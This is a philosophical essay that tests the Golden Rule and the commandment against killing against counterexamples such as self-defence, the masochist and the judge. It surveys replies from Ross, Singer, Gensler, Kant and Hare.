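# Counterexamples to the Golden Rule and to the prohibition on killing

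## What do the two maxims say, and what would count as a counterexample?

The Golden Rule ("do unto others as you would have them do unto you") and the commandment "thou shalt not kill" are among the best-known maxims in ethics. Both seem to have exceptions, though parents and teachers often pass them on as if they had none. The Golden Rule would allow a man who enjoys shouting matches to start one with his neighbour, and hardly anyone thinks that a woman does wrong when killing a man is her only way to stop him from murdering her. How much such cases count against the maxims depends on exactly what the maxims mean and what people want them for.

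### The wording of the maxims

The Golden Rule has a positive and a negative form. The positive form most familiar in the West is Matthew 7:12, part of the Sermon on the Mount, where Jesus says, "In everything do to others as you would have them do to you." He adds that this is "the law and the prophets". Washington State University's *The Golden Rule* (2016) explains that these are the first two parts of the Hebrew Bible, which would make the rule the essence of all Jewish teaching.

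Hillel, a rabbi of the generation before Jesus, put the rule negatively. In a Talmud story translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, a gentile asks the rabbi Shammai to teach him the whole Torah while he stands on one foot. Shammai drives him away, but Hillel converts him and tells him, "That which is hateful to you do not do to another." Hillel says the rest is interpretation and tells him to go and study it. Confucius had taught much the same some centuries earlier. In the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, the disciple Zigong asks for one word to live by. Confucius offers *shu*, translated as "reciprocity" in the version on WIST, a collection of quotations, and explains it as not doing to others what one does not want from them. The sinologist Tiziana Lippiello calls this passage the *locus classicus* of the Golden Rule in Chinese literature, but notes that about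 half of the *Analects* is of later date.

Some writers call the negative form the "silver rule", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* does. It is less demanding than the positive form because it doesn't require doing good to others, so a hermit who never meets anyone keeps it perfectly.

The prohibition on killing is in Exodus 20:13, among the Ten Commandments that God gives to Moses and the Israelites at Mount Sinai. In Sefaria's *The Ten Commandments*, it follows the command to honour one's parents and shares a verse with the bans on adultery, theft and false witness. It lists no exceptions and doesn't specify whom one may not kill. The King James Bible has "Thou shalt not kill", but nearly all the modern versions in Bible Hub's *Exodus 20:13* have "murder". Scholars disagree about which word better fits the Hebrew verb, but people commonly quote the maxim with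 "kill", and the plain sense of that word makes the claim strongest and easiest to test.

### How one case can refute a rule

Commands are neither true nor false, so to test them we have to turn them into claims. The commandment becomes "every act of killing a person is wrong". The positive Golden Rule becomes "whenever someone would want others to treat him in a certain way, he ought to treat them in that way", and the negative one "whenever someone would not want others to treat him in a certain way, it is wrong for him to treat them in that way". Each is a universal generalisation, a claim about every member of a class. "Every K is W" is false if even one K is not W, however many others are.

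The Ethics Institute at Kent Place's *The Golden Rule vs the Platinum Rule in a Healthcare Setting* gives an everyday example. Its author wants no cards, cakes or presents on her birthday. Suppose a colleague loves all three. Under the negative Golden Rule, she does wrong if she brings the colleague a cake, since she would hate to get one herself. But she plainly does nothing wrong, and this one case is enough to make the generalisation false.

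The standard counterexample to the commandment is self-defence. A man with a knife breaks into a woman's house to kill her, and she can survive only by killing him. McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, calls the permissibility of some such killings "an axiom in contemporary ethical theory" and notes that even many pacifists now concede it. Philosophers are much less sure why they are permissible, but the generalisation fails if the woman's act is permissible for any reason.

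A counterexample is a case where a rule applies but gives the wrong verdict. Someone defending the rule might argue that, properly understood, it does not cover the case, or that its verdict is unwelcome but correct.

A counterexample can also be hypothetical. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, points out that a moral principle has to do more than summarise past acts. If "it is wrong to harm others" did only that, it would imply nothing about a harm that someone is still considering. Most philosophers go further and take basic moral principles to be necessary truths, which hold in every possible situation. A merely possible situation can therefore refute them, which is why the literature contains so many invented cases.

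### Wrong all things considered, and wrong so far as it goes

"Killing is wrong" can mean that every killing is all-things-considered wrong, that is, wrong once every relevant consideration has been weighed. It can also mean that there is always a pro tanto reason against killing, which is a real reason that other reasons can outweigh.

The distinction owes most to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and can prevent a serious accident only by failing to turn up. He should break the promise, so "breaking a promise is always wrong, all things considered" is false. Ross argues that the promise still counts, because a decent person would feel some compunction about breaking it and recognise a duty to make it up to the friend, and neither would make sense if the promise had lapsed.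 He called the duty to keep the promise a "prima facie duty". He apologised for the phrase because it suggests something that only looks like a duty at first sight, whereas he meant a real feature of the act. He compared such duties to forces in physics. Gravity pulls on a body whether or not the body falls, and the body's actual motion depends on all the forces together.

A pro tanto reason also does more than break ties. Ross supposes that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. If only the total mattered, the extra unit would settle the question. Ross thinks it clearly does not, so the promise must have weight of its own.

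The case of the woman and the intruder refutes "every killing is all-things-considered wrong", but it may not refute "there is always a pro tanto reason against killing". If there were no reason against killing the intruder, she could just as well kill him when locking a door would keep her safe, and most people think she could not. This suggests that the reason is still present when she has to kill him, but it does not settle the matter, because a reason can also vanish altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* notes that a promise made under coercion may be no reason to do anything. Perhaps a murderous attack likewise cancels the reason against killing the attacker, but only when nothing short of killing will stop him. If so, the case would refute the pro tanto claim as well.

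The Golden Rule does worse here. It is hard to see how a person's own dislike of cake gives her even a weak reason not to bring her colleague a birthday cake. Her dislike is at most evidence about what other people dislike, and she already knows that her colleague is different.

### Axioms and guidelines

Treating a maxim as an axiom means holding that it is true without exception and that other duties derive from it. (McMahan uses "axiom" more loosely, for something that nearly everyone in the field accepts.) A rule can summarize other duties without being a premise from which they follow, so Hillel's answer to the convert and "the law and the prophets" need not be claims of this sort, though they can sound like them. *Quotes from The Golden Rule*, extracts from Jeffrey Wattles's history of the maxim, places Hillel's saying in a Jewish tradition of summary rules that give the mind a manageable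 focus. Nobody could deduce the Sabbath from the saying, and Hillel also told the convert to go and study. The commandment is one of ten, which makes it an even less likely source of other duties, so at most it could be exceptionless.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, looked for moral axioms and rejected the Golden Rule as one. In the *Methods of Ethics* he calls it "obviously unprecise in statement", since a person might want a partner in sin and be willing to be one in return. He accepted as self-evident the stricter, negative principle that it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way in which it would be wrong for B to treat A, unless some difference between their natures or circumstances justifies it. This principle is much less open to counterexamples than the Golden Rule, but it also settles much less, because nobody can apply it without already knowing which differences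 matter.

Sidgwick thought that rules forbidding particular kinds of act fared no better as axioms. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that this critique fails largely because Sidgwick did not clearly grasp what Ross would later call prima facie duty. Ross held that principles of prima facie duty are as self-evident as the axioms of mathematics. He explained the prominence of "thou shalt not kill" in the Decalogue by the duty not to harm others, which he thought more stringent than the duty to do them good. On his view, something close to the commandment is an axiom, so long as it claims only that killing is prima facie wrong. Judgements about what a person should actually do are never self-evident in this way. A triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, but no act is right merely because it fits some general description.

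A defeasible guideline claims less than Ross's principle, on which there is a reason against killing in every case. The guideline supports a conclusion unless something in the case defeats it, and it stays true even then. It can allow that in some unusual cases there is no reason against killing at all. A doctor can truly say that a drug relieves pain although it doesn't help a few patients, and "killing is wrong" might be true in a similar way. Philosophers disagree about how to make sense of such guidelines, and about whether they differ from rules with an incomplete list of exceptions.

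### Explaining and deciding

A moral principle can serve as a standard, which explains why acts are right or wrong, and as a guide, which helps someone decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is nearly useless to an investor, while "Have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice but explains little. Some principles are candidates for both roles, and Kant seems to have meant his categorical imperative, the demand to act only on maxims that one could will as universal law, to serve as both.

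One genuine counterexample refutes a maxim meant as an exceptionless standard, but a maxim meant as a guide can have many and still be worth using, provided that they are rare or that people do worse without it. Väyrynen makes this point about killing. "Killing is wrong" can guide people very reliably as things are, even if what fundamentally makes killings wrong is a narrower feature that some killings lack. Describing a lawless world in which most killings are self-defence does not make the guide unreliable in ours.

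The Golden Rule also seems better suited to being a guide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a rule of thumb for dealings among family, friends and neighbours, and as a device for teaching children ("How would you feel if?"). It suggests that many of the rule's supposed faults appear only when philosophers expand it into a universal principle. This defence seems right about teaching children, but a rule of thumb cannot explain why anything is wrong.

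Not every useful rule is a rule of thumb, however. Hill (2007), in *The Importance of Moral Rules and Principles*, argues that people need shared rules against acts like murder and assault partly because each person needs assurance about how others will behave. A rule could not give that assurance if anyone could set it aside whenever they judged that doing so would do more good.

### Five replies to an apparent counterexample

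Wattles finds three lasting responses to the early modern critics of the Golden Rule: some writers kept the rule and clarified it, some reformulated it, and some rejected or replaced it. Reformulating covers two different replies, and Wattles's list omits disputing the case itself, so there are five replies in all: reject the verdict on the case, reinterpret the rule, write in an exception, weaken the rule to a defeasible one, or give it up.

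Someone who rejects the verdict says that the rule was right and the intuition wrong. A strict pacifist says this about the woman and the intruder. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe said it about the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's plan to honour Harry Truman, who had authorised the bombings. She held that they were mass murder and that murder is forbidden whatever the consequences, as Stuchlik (2024) recounts in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*. On her view, anyone who offers the bombings as a case of justified murder has judged the case wrongly. This reply is logically consistent, but people who give it may have to accept verdicts that are very hard to believe.

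Anscombe also relied on reinterpretation, because she did not think that every killing is murder. She preferred to translate the commandment as "Thou shalt do no murder", which does not forbid every killing. But she saw that if "murder" just means wrongful killing, the commandment amounts to "Thou shalt not kill human beings in cases where thou shalt not". This is true but useless, because a person would have to work out whether a killing was wrong before knowing whether it was murder. A reinterpretation is useful only if it can describe what the rule forbids without including "wrong" in the description, and Anscombe spent years trying to do this for murder.

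The most natural repair is to add an exception to the rule. If the rule is "Killing is wrong except in self-defence", the intruder's death is no longer a counterexample. Hill similarly holds that one should keep a promise unless the other person grants a release or unforeseen circumstances defeat the promise's point. But the repaired rule is still a universal generalisation about a smaller class, so another case can refute it in the same way. Väyrynen's sample of a fully qualified principle about promises ends with a blank for whatever else may turn out to be relevant.

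Someone who gives up on filling in the blank may weaken the rule instead and say that killing is wrong other things being equal. This is uninformative if it means only "killing is wrong, except when it is not", so the weakened rule needs some account of when and why it has exceptions. Väyrynen illustrates such an account with inequality. Suppose that inequality is bad because it is unfair. Then if some people are worse off through their own free choice, and nothing unfair has happened, the absence of unfairness explains why this inequality is an exception.

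Someone who gives up the rule may only be replacing it with a better one. The Ethics Institute at Kent Place prefers the "Platinum Rule", under which people treat others as those others want to be treated, and this rule at least gives the right answer in the birthday cake case. Moral particularists, the best known of whom is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, go further and deny that morality depends on principles at all. The failure of one or two maxims gives their view little support, since the next candidate might do better. Particularists argue mainly that a consideration which favours an act in one situation may count for nothing, or even against it, in another.

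## Does the Golden Rule fail when people want different things?

The birthday cake case depends on a small difference in taste. George Bernard Shaw thought such differences were reason enough to drop the Golden Rule. In *Maxims for Revolutionists*, a set of aphorisms published with his play *Man and Superman* in 1903, he advised people not to treat others as they would like to be treated: "Their tastes may not be the same."

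### What the literal rule requires

Tapper, in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, calls the crudest version of Shaw's objection "the broccoli problem". He takes the example from the American philosopher Harry Gensler, who defended the rule at length in *Ethics and the Golden Rule* (2013). A host loves broccoli and his guest hates it. The argument against the literal rule is then:

1. Whenever someone would want others to treat him in a certain way, he ought to treat them in that way.
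2. The host would want others to serve him broccoli if he were their guest.
3. So the host ought to serve his guest broccoli.

The conclusion is false and the second premise is true by stipulation, so the first premise must be false. It fails because the phrase "as you would have them do unto you" makes the host's own wants the standard for how he treats the guest and leaves the guest's wants out of the argument.

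Tapper thinks this objection has limited reach because human values overlap a great deal. He accepts that the rule would have little application if people's tastes differed radically. He cites a survey of ethnographic records from sixty societies, which supports a list of seven common forms of cooperation, such as helping kin and returning favours. This is a fair defence of the rule as a guide, but it does not support the first premise. People who agree that hosts should feed their guests well may still disagree about broccoli, and a single guest who disagrees is enough to refute the premise.

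The rule can fail even when people's tastes match. Suppose a man with a garden and free evenings would love someone to surprise him with a puppy. By the first premise, he ought to surprise his sister with one. She likes dogs as much as he does, but she lives in a small flat and travels for work. The rule fails here because what he would have others do unto *him* depends on his circumstances as well as his tastes.

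The best-known case is the masochist, who wants others to hurt him and so, by the first premise, ought to hurt them. Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Redux* draws this conclusion from the literal wording. The problem is the phrase "would have", which covers any want, however harmful. Real masochists mostly want pain from particular partners on agreed terms, which wouldn't give them a duty to hurt strangers. But the argument works without a masochist, and in *The Not So Golden Rule* Flores also mentions a more familiar case, the person who wants complete honesty from everybody at all times.

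*In Defense of the Golden Rule* (2019) quotes the Christian writer Wayne Jackson, who replies that the masochist argument assumes that masochism is rational. It doesn't, because its first premise applies to whatever a person wants, rationally or not. Anyone who limits the premise to rational wants has already started to repair it. The negative form of the rule doesn't help much either. It gives the masochist no duty to hurt others, but it doesn't forbid him to hurt them, since he doesn't mind being hurt.

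Kant described a man with the opposite failing. Gould's *Clarifying Singer's Golden Rule* reproduces a footnote in which Kant remarks that many people would gladly go without help from others if this excused them from giving any. Such a man wants others to leave him to manage alone, so by the first premise he ought to leave them to manage alone, including a neighbour who has slipped on the ice and can't get up. Here "as you would have them do" makes a duty depend on a want, so a man who stops wanting a benefit no longer owes it to anyone.

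Tapper gives a version of this in which the agent is likeable, perhaps generous or just carefree about possessions. A man who owes someone $100 asks how he would want the other person to behave if the debt were owed to him instead. He would be happy never to be repaid, so he concludes that he need not pay. Tapper says his mistake is to treat a debt he owes like one owed to him, since he has a right to waive only the second.

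### Singer's general reading

In *The Golden Rule* (1963), the American philosopher Marcus Singer argued that objections like Shaw's depend on reading the rule too narrowly. On what he called the particular interpretation, a person must do for others the specific things he would have them do for him. On the general interpretation, he must treat others in the general way he would have them treat him. He wants them to take account of his interests, needs and wishes, which may be quite unlike theirs, so he ought to do the same for them.

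Shaw was a vegetarian, and presumably would not have wanted his hosts to serve him beef because they liked it. On the general reading, he therefore ought to consider other people's tastes, which he accused the rule of ignoring. W. T. Stace gave Shaw much the same answer in *The Concept of Morals* (1937). The general reading also gives the right answer in the other cases. The masochist wants people to heed his wishes about pain, so he must heed theirs. The man who wants others to respect his wish to be left alone must respect his neighbour's wish for help.

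But why should the host's general want count and not his particular one? He wants people to consider his tastes, but he also wants broccoli, and if each want produces a duty, then he ought to serve the broccoli and also ought not to. Singer answered that the Golden Rule is a principle, not a moral rule. A moral rule picks out a kind of act as right or wrong, whereas a principle of this sort gives a method for working out such rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the distinction is so sharp. "Do nice things" is a rule, yet one can still derive more specific guidance from it, such as leaving muffins on a neighbour's doormat the morning after a funeral.

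Wattles makes a better argument by applying the rule to the way one uses it. The host would not want other people to choose his dinner by consulting only their own tastes, so he shouldn't choose theirs that way. This works for most people, but not for a man who enjoys surprises and would be delighted if every host served him whatever the host liked best. Where the argument does work, it also proves that the literal rule gives the host incompatible duties. That is a good reason to give up the literal rule, but it hardly shows that the rule was sound all along.

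Singer wrote that, on the general reading, a person should act on the standards he would have others apply to him, "respecting, but not necessarily acceding to, their wishes and desires", but he admitted that the rule alone doesn't determine those standards. Gould complains that the rule therefore leaves "right" and "good" undefined, and that people define them by the customs of their own society. He reports that of three Christian churches in one southern American city, all presumably committed to the rule, one held that racial segregation was ethical, another that it was unethical, and the third that it was neither.

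Tapper goes further and says the rule does nothing to settle what the standards should be. This seems too strong, because a host who never wonders what his guests can eat breaks the rule on any version of Singer's reading. Still, two neighbours who disagree about loud music could each take full account of the other's wishes and be no closer to knowing who should give way.

### Gensler's same-situation clause

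Gensler's revision of the rule is more exact. *Living the Golden Rule*, a course adapted from his book with his cooperation, gives it as "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." This differs from the familiar wording in three ways.

The word "only" makes Gensler's version a limit on how people may treat others, so it never requires an act merely because the agent would enjoy being treated that way. The literal rule, by contrast, could require a host to serve broccoli because he would like some.

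"Consent" replaces "would have". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "would have" might mean what someone wishes for, wants, prefers, or is merely prepared to accept, and that these can differ. A man might wish for lavish generosity from everyone but be prepared to accept ordinary fairness.

The same-situation clause provides most of the answer. Under it, the agent imagines himself in the other person's exact place, with that person's likes and dislikes as well as his circumstances. Walker and Walker's *The Golden Rule Revisited* retells an example of Derek Parfit's that shows why simply exchanging roles is not enough. A white hotel owner turns away guests who are not white, and says he would accept it if non-white owners turned away whites. But he is imagining exclusion from a hotel he could easily do without, while the black guests he turns away are excluded from most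 hotels. To test what he would accept in their position, he would have to imagine facing that too.

Gensler also specifies when the consent has to be given. The agent asks whether he is willing now for someone to treat him like this if he were ever in the other person's place. The question concerns his present attitude to an imagined case, and not the attitude he would have if the case were real. A toddler reaches for an electric socket and screams when her father pulls her away. If he were a toddler he would scream as well. But he is willing now that someone should have pulled him away when he was that age, so he can stop her without violating the rule. (Gensler uses the same device to answer Kant's complaint that a criminal could turn the rule against his judge.)

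Strictly, the rule forbids the combination of doing something to another person and being unwilling to have it done to oneself in the same situation. Gensler divides the use of the rule into four steps, which he abbreviates as KITA: know, imagine, test for consistency, act. The masochist would go through them as follows.

1. *Know.* He finds out how his action would affect the other person, whom Gensler calls Xavier. Xavier hates pain and gets nothing from it.
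2. *Imagine.* He pictures having the pain inflicted on him as Xavier would experience it, with Xavier's loathing of it and none of his own pleasure.
3. *Test for consistency.* He asks whether he is now willing that, if he were in Xavier's situation, someone should hurt him. What he likes is pain that he enjoys, and this would be pain that he did not enjoy, so he is presumably unwilling.
4. *Act.* Hurting Xavier would now be inconsistent with what he is willing to undergo, so he leaves Xavier alone.

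By the same steps, the guest isn't served broccoli and the sister isn't given a puppy. The steps also forbid Kant's self-reliant man to leave someone on the ice who wants help, if he is unwilling to be left there himself in the same situation. If he really is willing, they allow it.

The masochist could pass too. If he hates himself and wants to suffer whether or not he enjoys it, he might be willing for someone to hurt him even in Xavier's situation. For such people Gensler adds a proviso about flawed desires. According to Tapper, these are desires that are immoral, psychologically unhealthy or based on false information. The proviso deals with the self-hating masochist, but the person applying the rule now needs some other way of telling which desires are immoral. Flores argues that when someone follows the rule and does something terrible, people call his desires defective, and so rely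 on the ordinary moral principles that the rule was supposed to support.

Tapper thinks his debtor defeats Gensler's version as well, since there is nothing flawed about being carefree with money. Gensler has a good answer. The debtor may be willing to go unpaid even when he imagines being a creditor who wants the money, in which case his default is consistent with his attitudes. But Gensler's rule forbids inconsistency without implying that whatever is consistent is permissible. *Living the Golden Rule* describes it as necessary but not sufficient for a moral code, and as no replacement for ordinary moral norms. So the debtor can pass Gensler's test and still owe $100, though the duty to pay debts then needs a basis other than Gensler's rule.

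Flores also argues that nobody can accurately imagine being someone else. Gensler wants people to picture themselves "vividly and accurately" in another's place. Flores uses the film *Being John Malkovich*, in which a man named Craig climbs through a small door and experiences what the actor experiences. According to Flores, if Craig has precisely Malkovich's experiences, including his reactions, nothing is left to make him Craig. But if he is still aware of being Craig, he can't know that his experiences are the same as Malkovich's.

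This asks for far more accuracy than the rule needs. A cook who has never felt disgust at meat can know that a vegetarian guest would hate to be served steak, and can decide whether he would accept such treatment if he felt as she does. Flores considers the reply that only the relevant features matter, and objects that "accurate" means precisely true. But a description can be precisely true without being complete, just as a street map can be accurate without showing the trees. The practical worry seems more serious. The psychologist Michael McCullough (2019), in *The Golden Rule: Gold or Fool's Gold?*, likes Gensler's procedure but doubts that most people would take the time to go through it.

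### The Platinum Rule

The Platinum Rule, which says to treat people as they want to be treated, is a much shorter repair. ACOFP (2021), an American association of family physicians, recommends it because patients differ in what they value and what they regard as respect. Singer discussed the same formula in 1963 as the "inversion" of the Golden Rule. The Platinum Rule settles the broccoli case, and the masochist can't use it to justify hurting anybody who doesn't want to be hurt.

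The Platinum Rule requires knowledge that people often lack. Whitman College's *Today's Challenges Call for Yesterday's Wisdom* (2023) notes that one needs some intimacy with a person to know how he wants to be treated. This is no great difficulty when there is time to ask him. But the rule is also a universal generalisation: whenever someone wants another person to treat him in a certain way, that person ought to do so. If an addict wants a friend to supply him with heroin, the rule implies that the friend ought to supply it. Jackson raises the example of drugs against the inverted rule, and it is a clear counterexample.

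People who want too much are another counterexample to the inverted rule. Walker and Walker credit Peter Singer with observing that the rule, taken literally, would oblige someone to hand over his property or become a slave if another person wanted him to. The phrase "as they want" lets the recipient's wants create duties without limit. One might change it to what people would want if they were calm and well informed. This may help with the addict, who might then want something else, but not with a greedy man, who can be calm and well informed and still want his neighbour's house.

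Gensler's version handles both cases better. The neighbour can refuse to hand over the house if he is willing to be refused when he makes similar demands, and nearly everyone is. Gensler uses the term "Doormat Fallacy" for the assumption that the Golden Rule requires people always to do what others want. The addict's friend can ask himself whether he is now willing for a friend to refuse him heroin if he were addicted and craving it. Most people would say yes, and many would be grateful for the refusal.

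However, this success revives part of Shaw's complaint. Suppose a teetotaller is planning a dinner for people who enjoy wine. He imagines being one of them, with their taste for wine, and asks whether he is now willing for a host to keep wine from him in that situation for his own good. He is, since he thinks wine is bad for people. So the rule allows him to serve them water, although they are adults who drink moderately. He imagined having their tastes, as the same-situation clause requires, but he judged those tastes by his own values because the rule requires only his present consent. We need a view about when a person's wants deserve deference to explain why it is all right to overrule the addict but not the dinner guests, and Gensler's rule doesn't contain one.

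The Platinum Rule works best where that question already has an accepted answer. Walker and Walker think it suits medical decisions such as whether to withdraw life support or attempt heroic surgery, which should depend on what the patient would wish rather than what the doctor would wish in his place. In these cases the patient is deciding about his own body, but a doctor has no duty to prescribe whatever drug a patient asks for.

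### Do the repairs change the rule?

Tapper holds that "as you would be done by" is what makes the Golden Rule distinctive, and that any interpretation has to preserve it. By that standard the Platinum Rule is a different rule, because it no longer considers the agent's own wants. Singer's reading is borderline. It starts from how the agent would have others treat him, but nearly everybody wants consideration, so it amounts to much the same thing as "take account of other people's wishes", which doesn't mention the agent. Gensler's reading preserves the most of the phrase, because the agent's own consent is still the test.

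Defenders reply that the repairs only spell out what sensible people meant from the start. McCullough says most of the philosophers' worries are silly unless the person following the rule reasons like a five-year-old. A masochist knows that other people have different tastes. Scarboro Missions' *Using the Golden Rule in difficult situations*, written for teaching, includes the words "if you were in the other's position" in its statement of the rule. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka, quoted in Ratio Juris's *The Golden Rule: An Introduction* (2011), makes a similar point about the Gospels. Jesus's saying doesn't include the word "good", but in Matthew it closes a passage on the good that parents do for their children, so she thinks he obviously meant good treatment.

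This is a reasonable way to read any short saying. If a host tells his guests to help themselves to anything in the fridge, a guest who takes the host's insulin has misunderstood him. A mother who asks her son "How would you feel if...?" does not want him to conclude that his sister enjoys wrestling because he does. The reply therefore seems right for differences in taste and circumstance, and Shaw's objection refutes only a literal reading that few people ever intended.

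It is less convincing for the other parts of Gensler's version. Hardly anyone who repeats the rule has a view about whether consent should be present or hypothetical. And people's rejection of the masochist's conclusion doesn't show that they understood the rule in Gensler's way, because they would also reject that conclusion if they took the rule literally but already knew that hurting people is wrong.

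The Golden Rule also risks circularity, the danger Anscombe saw in defining murder as wrongful killing. If the rule means "do good things to others", or, in Gould's paraphrase, "do to others what you think it right for them to do to you", then a person has to know what is good or right before applying it. Gensler's formula mostly avoids this, because "consent" and "the same situation" are not moral terms, though the proviso about flawed desires reintroduces "immoral". Tapper suggests reinterpreting the rule to say that people should do for others the acts of justice and benevolence they would want for themselves, which openly accepts the circularity. He thinks this would make the rule's wide appeal easier to understand, since the rule would no longer have to explain what justice and benevolence require.

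## Does the Golden Rule fail for judges, fanatics and people with several others to consider?

Gensler's version of the Golden Rule handles the cases of hosts and masochists because people applying it must imagine the other person's exact situation, including their tastes. Kant's objections, in a short footnote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), go beyond differences in taste. He quotes the negative form of the rule in Latin, calls it trivial, and says it follows from his own principle only "with various limitations".

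### Kant's footnote

Kant argues that the Golden Rule cannot be a universal law because it provides no basis for three kinds of duty. The first is duties to oneself. The second is duties to help others, since a man who wants no help would owe none. The third is the duties people strictly owe one another, since a criminal could use the rule to argue against the judge who punishes him.

Kant's examples of duties to oneself are the duty not to kill oneself to escape misery and the duty to develop one's talents. Neither follows from the Golden Rule, which is about how to treat other people. If people really have duties to themselves, then not every duty derives from the Golden Rule. But such duties aren't counterexamples to the rule itself, because a rule can't be wrong about cases it doesn't cover.

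Kant's own arguments for duties to oneself are not very strong. R. M. Hare (1997), in *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?*, points out that a person could consistently will that everyone facing intolerable pain should end their life, or that everyone lucky enough to be able to live in idleness should do so. Hare, who built his own moral theory around a Golden Rule argument, thought that such arguments work only for duties to other people.

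The objection about helping is more serious, because the self-reliant man can refuse to help others without breaking even Gensler's version of the rule, if he really is willing for others to leave him on the ice. Kant thought his own test would rule out this refusal.

### Kant's alternative

Under Kant's test, the categorical imperative, a person may act only on a maxim, the principle behind his act, that he could will as a universal law. Kant imagines a man who needs money and plans to borrow it by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and nobody could borrow money by making them. So the man can't act on his maxim and also will that everyone else act on it. It makes no difference whether he would mind other people breaking their promises to him.

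The maxim of never helping anyone is harder to rule out. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone followed it. But he argues that nobody can will such a world, because a person might one day need help and would have deprived himself of it.

Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, argues that this test differs from the Golden Rule, although the two sound alike. On her reading, anyone who has ends also wills the means to them, so far as he is rational. Nobody can predict all his future ends or what he will need to achieve them. So every rational person, whether or not he likes receiving help, wills to have it when he needs it, and he can't also will a world in which nobody helps. The test is therefore supposed to give everyone the same answer, whereas the Golden Rule's results vary with the preferences of the person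 applying it.

It is doubtful whether this works against every self-reliant man, since one of them might prefer the failure of all his projects to owing anybody a favour. Kleingeld replies that this would be irrational, because he would be adopting ends while rejecting means that they might require. If he made self-reliance his highest end, above his moral duties, she thinks it would probably be what Kant called a "passion", which is a form of evil. She may be right, but her reply looks a lot like Gensler's proviso about flawed desires. Both rely on a separate judgement about which desires are acceptable in order to exclude the awkward person.

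Kant's test also depends on how people describe their maxims. Hare notes that the borrower could will that people break promises in exactly his circumstances, where he can get away with it and the practice of promising would survive. Kant's test is closer to the Golden Rule than his contempt for the rule suggests. According to Hare's *Euthanasia* (1975), both base morality on what a person can will for everyone.

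### The judge and the criminal

Pogge (2011) puts Kant's third objection bluntly. A judge wouldn't like to spend many years in jail, so presumably she should let a murderer go free. The negative form of the rule, read literally, does imply this. If it is wrong to treat people in ways we would not want to be treated, then it is wrong to send anybody to prison.

The same-situation clause requires the judge to imagine herself in the murderer's exact situation, but Gensler's question is about her present attitude toward being imprisoned in that situation. She can be willing now for a court to imprison her if she ever commits a murder, even though she knows that she would hate prison, long to go free as the murderer does, and probably beg the court for mercy. She can therefore sentence him without violating the rule.

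The judge's answer presumably depends on more than the murderer and herself. She may think that murderers deserve prison, a moral belief she did not get from the Golden Rule. Or she may be thinking of the people this murderer would otherwise kill. A rule that covered only the judge and the murderer would leave these people out.

### Several people at once

Leaving people out is a greater problem when the two people dealing with each other are both happy with the arrangement. A builder pays a safety inspector to approve a block of flats with dangerous wiring. Each would gladly make the same deal in the other's position, so each treats the other as he would like to be treated. If the Golden Rule covered only their dealings with each other, it would allow the bribe.

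The obvious reply is that the future tenants are "others" too. The builder exposes them to a fire, and he is presumably unwilling to be exposed to one in the same way. Gensler's rule then forbids the bribe, because the builder must be able to consent from the position of everyone he affects, and he can't consent from the tenants' position.

Sometimes nobody can satisfy everyone affected. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, Anna and Ben, who will both die without it. She would want the dose if she were either patient, so the literal positive rule implies that she ought to give it to Anna and also to Ben. She can't do both, so this is a counterexample even though both patients want the same thing.

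Gensler's version avoids the contradiction because it only limits what the doctor may do. She can give the dose to Anna if she is willing for a doctor to withhold it from her if she were in Ben's situation. She might be willing if Anna was more likely to recover, or if the doctor had tossed a coin. She would probably not be willing if Anna's family had paid a bribe for the dose. So the rule excludes some ways of choosing but leaves several open, and the doctor needs something other than the rule to decide which of those is right.

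### Hare's debtor

Hare wanted a method that would also settle cases like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he relied on two features of moral judgements. They are *universalizable*, meaning that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every relevantly similar case. They are also *prescriptive*, meaning that anyone who sincerely accepts that a person ought to do something also accepts the instruction "Let him do it."

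In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to imprison their debtors.

1. B is inclined to say, "I ought to put A into prison, because he won't pay me."
2. Since that judgement is universalizable, B must accept that any creditor in his position ought to imprison his debtor, and so that C ought to imprison B.
3. Since that judgement is prescriptive, B must accept the instruction "Let C put me into prison."
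4. B does not accept this instruction, so he can't sincerely say that he ought to imprison A.

LeMasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that C need not exist, because we can ask B what he says now about an imagined case in which he is the debtor. So B's reason for backing down isn't fear of C. Like Gensler, Hare asks about B's present attitude, not the one he would have as a debtor.

B could try to escape the argument by finding a difference between the two debts, such as that A is rich and B is penniless. Hare allows this only if B would let the difference count when it favoured somebody else, so B can't appeal merely to the fact that he is the creditor in this case. B could also refuse to make any moral judgement, or say that imprisoning A is morally indifferent. Hare concedes that his argument can't stop B from doing either, or make him think morally. It can only make him give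 up the claim that he ought to imprison A.

Kant's criminal might hope to argue in the same way that the judge can't say she ought to send him to prison, since she doesn't want to go there either. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) extended the method to "multilateral" cases, in which the interests of all the parties matter. The judge has to imagine herself in turn as the murderer, each of the people he might attack, and everyone else her decision affects. In his later paper on Kant, Hare says that to will a maxim universally, she must be willing to undergo whatever she would suffer in each position, though she also gets whatever good things she would enjoy there. Prison is bad, but being murdered is generally worse, so she can prescribe prison if it prevents enough murders. The doctor can use the same method to give the dose to whichever patient has more to gain.

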